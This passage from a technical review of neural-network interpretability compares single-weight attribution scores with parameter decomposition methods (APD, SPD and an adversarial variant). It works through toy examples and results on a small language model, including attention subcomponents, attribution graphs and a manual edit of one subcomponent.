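$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\ 2 & 4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 3\\ 3 & 3\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the layer's input is always (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the model's two logits are the sum and difference of the layer's outputs. On (1, 1), the outputs are 6 and 6, so the logits are 12 and 0. The second matrix on the right turns (1, 1) into zeros, so removing it doesn't change these logits. On (1, −1), the outputs are 2 and −2, so the logits are 0 and 4, and the matrix of 3s contributes nothing. The layer therefore does two computations, each of which uses all four weights.

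The weight-times-gradient scores for the top logit have absolute values of 4, 2, 2 and 4 on both inputs. All four weights count as active each time, and the overlap score is 1, even though the two inputs use completely different parts of the layer.

The scores also depend on the choice of coordinates. Rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change them, but rotating an attention head's values does. The V matrix produces a value vector and the O matrix multiplies it, so rotating the vector in V and undoing the rotation in O leaves the output unchanged. Suppose the input is 1, the V weights are 2 and 0, and the O weights are 3 and 0. The output is 6, and each matrix has one weight that scores 6 and one that scores 0. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both V weights are 1.41 and both O weights are 2.12. The output is still 6, but all four weights now score 3. If a rotation spread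 a score of 0.001 evenly over the 128 coordinates of a head in Llama-2-7B, each weight would score 0.000008, below Wang and colleagues' threshold. Nobody knows how much this affects their counts, since training may favour some coordinates over others.

### Components that add up to the model

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, propose a different unit, the parameter component. A component has one number for every weight in the model, so it can span any combination of neurons, heads and layers. Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), trains a set of components to add up to the model's weights, while keeping each component as simple as possible and using as few as possible on any one input.

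The two matrices on the right of the equation above do well on all three. Single weights also add up to the model and are as simple as possible, but the model needs a great many of them for each input.

APD repeats four steps during training:

1. Add up all the components and penalise the squared difference from the model's weights.
2. Run the original model on an input, backpropagate once from each output, and use the gradients to estimate how much each component matters for that input.
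3. Add up only the k components with the highest estimates, run the model with those weights alone, and penalise the difference from the original output.
4. Penalise the active components for complexity. The rank of a matrix is the number of column-times-row products needed to build it, and the penalty favours components with a low rank in few layers.

In their experiments, k sets the average number of active components over a batch, so the number can vary from one input to the next.

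The estimate in the second step is

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o}{\partial \theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\right)^2}$$

Here $f_o$ is one of the model's d outputs, and $P_{c,i}$ is the part of weight $\theta_i$ that belongs to component c. The inner sum is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the component were subtracted from the model. If there is only one output and the component contains only the weight $\theta_i$, at its full value, the formula becomes $\lvert\theta_i\,\partial f/\partial\theta_i\rvert$, the absolute score. APD's attribution therefore extends the weight-times-gradient score from single weights to any direction in weight space.

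In the small layer, all four gradients of the top logit are 1 on the input (1, 1). The matrix of 3s gets an attribution of 12, and the other matrix gets 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. On (1, −1), the attributions are 0 and 4. On both inputs, the attributions equal the true effects of removing each part. The terms must keep their signs until they are summed, because adding absolute values would give 12 and 4 on both inputs.

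Braun and colleagues use description length to trade off how many components are active against how simple they are. Identifying an active component among C takes log₂C bits, and describing it takes another α bits per unit of rank. With 1,024 components and α = 8, two active components of rank one take 36 bits, while a merged component of rank two takes 26. But when only one of the two is needed, the description takes 18 bits if they are separate and still 26 if they are merged. Merging therefore shortens the description on average if both are active in more than 44% of the cases where at least one is. A larger α raises this threshold, so what counts as one mechanism depends partly on a number the researcher chooses.

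### Results on toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose mechanisms they already had a good idea of. One is a toy model, introduced by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, that compresses 5 inputs into 2 numbers, or 40 into 10, and then reconstructs them. Most inputs are zero at any time, and only the weight matrix columns for the non-zero inputs matter. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns (average cosines of 0.998 and 0.996) but were about 11% and 6.5% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split up a matrix, could have found at most 2 components in the smaller model and 10 in the larger one. However, the columns share no weights, so sorting single weights into groups would also have worked here.

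A network with 50 neurons is a better test of whether directions are needed. It has to compute x + ReLU(x) for 100 inputs, each entering along its own random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, so the computations share both neurons and weights. APD found 100 components that each handled one input. Removing half of the components barely changed the output in most cases if the ones for the current input were kept, but caused a large error if they were removed. Some components also helped compute the output for a second input, and this was more common in a version with the neurons divided between two layers.

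### Learning which parts can be removed

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, give three reasons for replacing APD. Each component takes as much memory as the whole model. APD works only within a narrow range of settings, and researchers have to choose k in advance, usually without knowing how many components an input needs. Finally, gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of an ablation, for instance when a function is saturated.

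The SPD method splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. A subcomponent of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 8,192 numbers, whereas an APD component for Llama-2-7B would take almost seven billion. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. Researchers can later group subcomponents that act together into full components, which may span several layers.

SPD also replaces the gradient with a prediction. Small neural networks, trained alongside the subcomponents, predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. Each training step then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

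$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad r \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

and penalises any change in the model's output. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, and one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Another penalty, on $g^p$, pushes all the importances down. The importance of a subcomponent should therefore stay high only if weakening it would change the output.

This can detect redundancy that a gradient misses. In the earlier example f = min(1, w₁ + w₂), with both weights equal to 1, both gradient scores are 0. If SPD gave both weights an importance of 0, then half the time the sum of their masked values would fall below 1 and the output would change. Importances of 1 and 0, or of 0.5 and 0.5, would prevent this. The penalty favours 1 and 0 if p is below 1, and 0.5 and 0.5 if p is above 1. When parts can replace each other, their importances therefore depend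 partly on the value of p chosen for training.

The test uses random combinations because a test that removes all the unimportant parts at once is too easy to pass. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) describe a decomposition that would pass this easier test but explain nothing. It has one component for each training input, which reproduces the model's output on that input, and a final component that makes the total equal the model's weights. This decomposition is a lookup table that needs only one component for each input. It fails under random masks because they partly switch on the components for other inputs, which makes the output wrong.

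On the network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs, Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the columns with an average cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 1% of the originals. They also decomposed networks on which APD had struggled or failed, including one whose neurons were spread over three layers.

The two methods gave different results for the single layer of 50 neurons. Both split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each input. APD also split the weights leading out of the neurons into 100 parts, but SPD split them into 50 subcomponents that seem to form a single component of rank 50. The researchers hadn't known beforehand which result was right. They prefer SPD's result because it matches the neurons' measured contributions more closely, and they attribute APD's result to a poor choice of k.

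SPD also produced about one outgoing part for each input when the penalty on importance was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that this splitting largely disappeared once they prevented masks from falling slightly below zero. Researchers can notice such an error in a toy network because they have some idea of the correct answer, but in a language model they may have nothing to check the result against.

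### Searching for the worst combination

Random masks can miss rare failures. If the output changed only when 20 particular subcomponents were all below half strength, random masks would reveal the problem about once in a million tries. In adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), released in April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also search for the most damaging masks. They adjust the masks step by step, within the range that the importances allow, using the gradient of the output error with respect to the masks to increase the error. The gradient only guides this search, and they measure the damage by running the masked model.

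VPD also penalises subcomponents for being needed often. The researchers had noticed that some subcomponents were used for two unrelated computations, one when the incoming signal was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. The sum of two unrelated rank-one matrices can also have rank one, so limiting the rank doesn't always separate unrelated computations.

They applied VPD to a four-layer language model they had trained themselves. It has 67 million weights, about 28 million of them in the 24 attention and feed-forward matrices that they decomposed. A single transformer predicts all the causal importances. Going by the dimensions in the paper, it has more than 500 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model.

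| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Average number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 9,972 | 205.0 |

At each token position, the model needs about 2% of its subcomponents. Fewer than 800,000 numbers specify these active subcomponents, compared with 28 million weights. But a column-times-row product usually has no zeros, so one active subcomponent can involve every weight in its matrix. With 205 active subcomponents in 24 matrices, nearly every weight could be in use. Wang and colleagues' finding that more than half of the weights in some layers are active is therefore compatible with a model that uses only a few of its mechanisms at a time.

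In the four-layer model, the last layer needs the most subcomponents, whereas Wang and colleagues' counts of active weights decrease in the deep half of the 32-layer Llama-2-7B. The models are too different for this to count as a contradiction, but a result about depth may depend on whether we count weights or subcomponents.

### How well the parts reproduce the model

The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of subcomponents. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

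| Version of the model | Loss | Perplexity | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 15.2 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 17.1 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 18.9 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 20.5 | 8% |

The small differences in loss matter, as the last column shows. With only the important subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training. Random masks do less damage than removing all the unimportant subcomponents, so some of the unimportant ones must still help a little.

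The decomposition does less well in the worst-case test. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the predicted probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. It was 0.83 after a search of 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can still ruin the output. The researchers want a more robust decomposition, but not necessarily a perfectly robust one, because a search can also add up tiny disturbances from many parts that hardly matter. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

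They also compared VPD with transcoders, networks that imitate a feed-forward layer using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both were trained for the same objective, although the transcoders did worse than VPD when the test differed from the training objective.

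The methods also differ in how they use extra capacity. Larger transcoders used more units, often by splitting one unit into several narrower ones, but VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether its capacity was half or four times that of the main experiment. This stability is good evidence that the number of parts reflects something about the model, though it doesn't guarantee that the parts are the right ones.

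To test whether the subcomponents were interpretable, the researchers gave a language model several passages on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, then asked the model to pick the odd one out. After they discarded importances below 0.1, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way. Many subcomponents respond to recognisable kinds of text, such as forms of the verb "to be" or words like "and" and "or". This makes them easier to label, but a label that describes when a subcomponent matters doesn't explain what it does.

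### Attention computations spread across heads

Studies of attention usually treat each head as a unit, as Bair and colleagues did when they removed heads to disable skills. But a subcomponent of the Q or K matrix can span all the heads in a layer. Bushnaq and colleagues found that no Q or K subcomponent in layer 1 of their model was confined to just one of the layer's six heads.

For example, one Q subcomponent matters on 96.7% of tokens, and one K subcomponent on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to the previous token and others just before it. Their weights are largest in the head that attends most to these tokens, but are also substantial in other heads. Removing the Q subcomponent strongly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head where that attention had been high, while removing any other Q subcomponent had no distinguishable effect.

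The same Q subcomponent also works with a different K subcomponent, which responds mainly to punctuation and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Even a subcomponent can therefore take part in more than one behaviour, so the natural unit of explanation here seems to be a pair of subcomponents.

Other computations are more local. A Q subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" pairs with K subcomponents that respond to "it" and "there". Together they detect phrases like "there is", mostly in one head and less in a second. They sometimes mistakenly link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

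### Gradients in the interaction graphs

VPD no longer uses gradients to decide which subcomponents matter, but Bushnaq and colleagues still use them to estimate how subcomponents affect one another. For a source s and a target t, the strength of the connection is

$$\mathrm{attr}(s \to t) = \left(\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\right)^{*} a_s\,g_s$$

The activation a measures how strongly the vector entering a matrix matches the subcomponent's row, and g is the causal importance. The star means that the gradient is not allowed to pass through any other subcomponent, so the result includes only the direct effect. Apart from the factor g, the result is again a value multiplied by a gradient, and the researchers acknowledge that it can misjudge effects in the same way.

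One graph traces how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", to which it gives a probability of 0.586. When the researchers kept as few subcomponents as possible and removed the rest, six were enough to raise the probability to 0.895. These six suggest a simple explanation, in which one path carries the information that a princess is female and another detects that a pronoun may follow the verb. But when the researchers searched for damaging masks that could partly restore the removed subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. When they pruned a graph with such masks in mind, they kept 150 subcomponents, and the worst-case probability was 0.443.

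So six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out most of what determines it. Some of the others suppress competing predictions. For the prompt "The prince lost", which differs by one word, the larger graph has 160 subcomponents, and only 95 of the 150 in the princess graph appear there at the same positions.

Bushnaq and colleagues warn that explaining an attribution graph isn't the same as explaining the computation. The graph shows how strongly one part of the model influenced another on a particular prompt, but not the function that connects them, and nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Single-weight scores have the same limitation. A score of 6 for a weight doesn't show what would happen if the weight were halved or the input changed.

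### Editing one subcomponent by hand

A more practical test of a decomposition is whether people can use it to change a model predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, by predicting "o" after characters such as a colon. Because colons have many other uses, the change should affect only emoticons. They found a subcomponent that is active almost only at the start of emoticons, and replaced the column that determines what it adds to the residual stream with one that promotes "o".

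The edit worked without any training, but it also changed predictions elsewhere. The researchers also trained LoRA adapters on 10 or 947 examples to make the same change. At the same success rate, the adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. The adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text.

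The researchers say they chose this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents specific to emoticons, so the result can't show how often such edits would work. But they also used the same subcomponent to find training examples for the adapters, which would otherwise have needed another source of labelled text. The approach may therefore be most useful where labelled examples are scarce.

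### The case for single-weight scores

Parameter decomposition still has basic problems besides robustness. Researchers have no general measure of how simple a component is, so they use rank and frequency of use as substitutes. Their method groups only subcomponents that matter at the same token position, so it can miss mechanisms that work across positions, as many in attention do. The approach also assumes that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights. Braun and colleagues say that whether this holds for networks larger than their toy ones is an empirical question.

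Scale is the other obstacle. Wang and colleagues scored the weights of models with 7 and 13 billion weights, about 100 to 200 times as many as the model that VPD decomposed in full. Computing the scores takes one forward and one backward pass per text and no training. VPD has to train the subcomponents and a large network that predicts their importance, and search repeatedly for damaging masks.

Single weights are also defined by the model itself, so two researchers with the same model, text and output will calculate the same scores, apart from rounding, whereas two decompositions can differ because of a penalty or a starting point. Single weights are the natural choice for pruning and quantization, because these methods remove or round the stored numbers. Some single weights also clearly matter by themselves, since models collapse without their super weights.

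The two approaches can also be combined. Once the gradient of an output is available, taking its dot product with any direction in weight space gives that direction's first-order score with little extra computation. Researchers could compare these scores for all 9,972 subcomponents of the 67-million-weight model with the learned importances and with the results of actual ablations. They could also check whether two texts with a high overlap score need the same subcomponents. In the four-weight layer at the start of this section they don't, and a test on a real language model would show how common such cases are.
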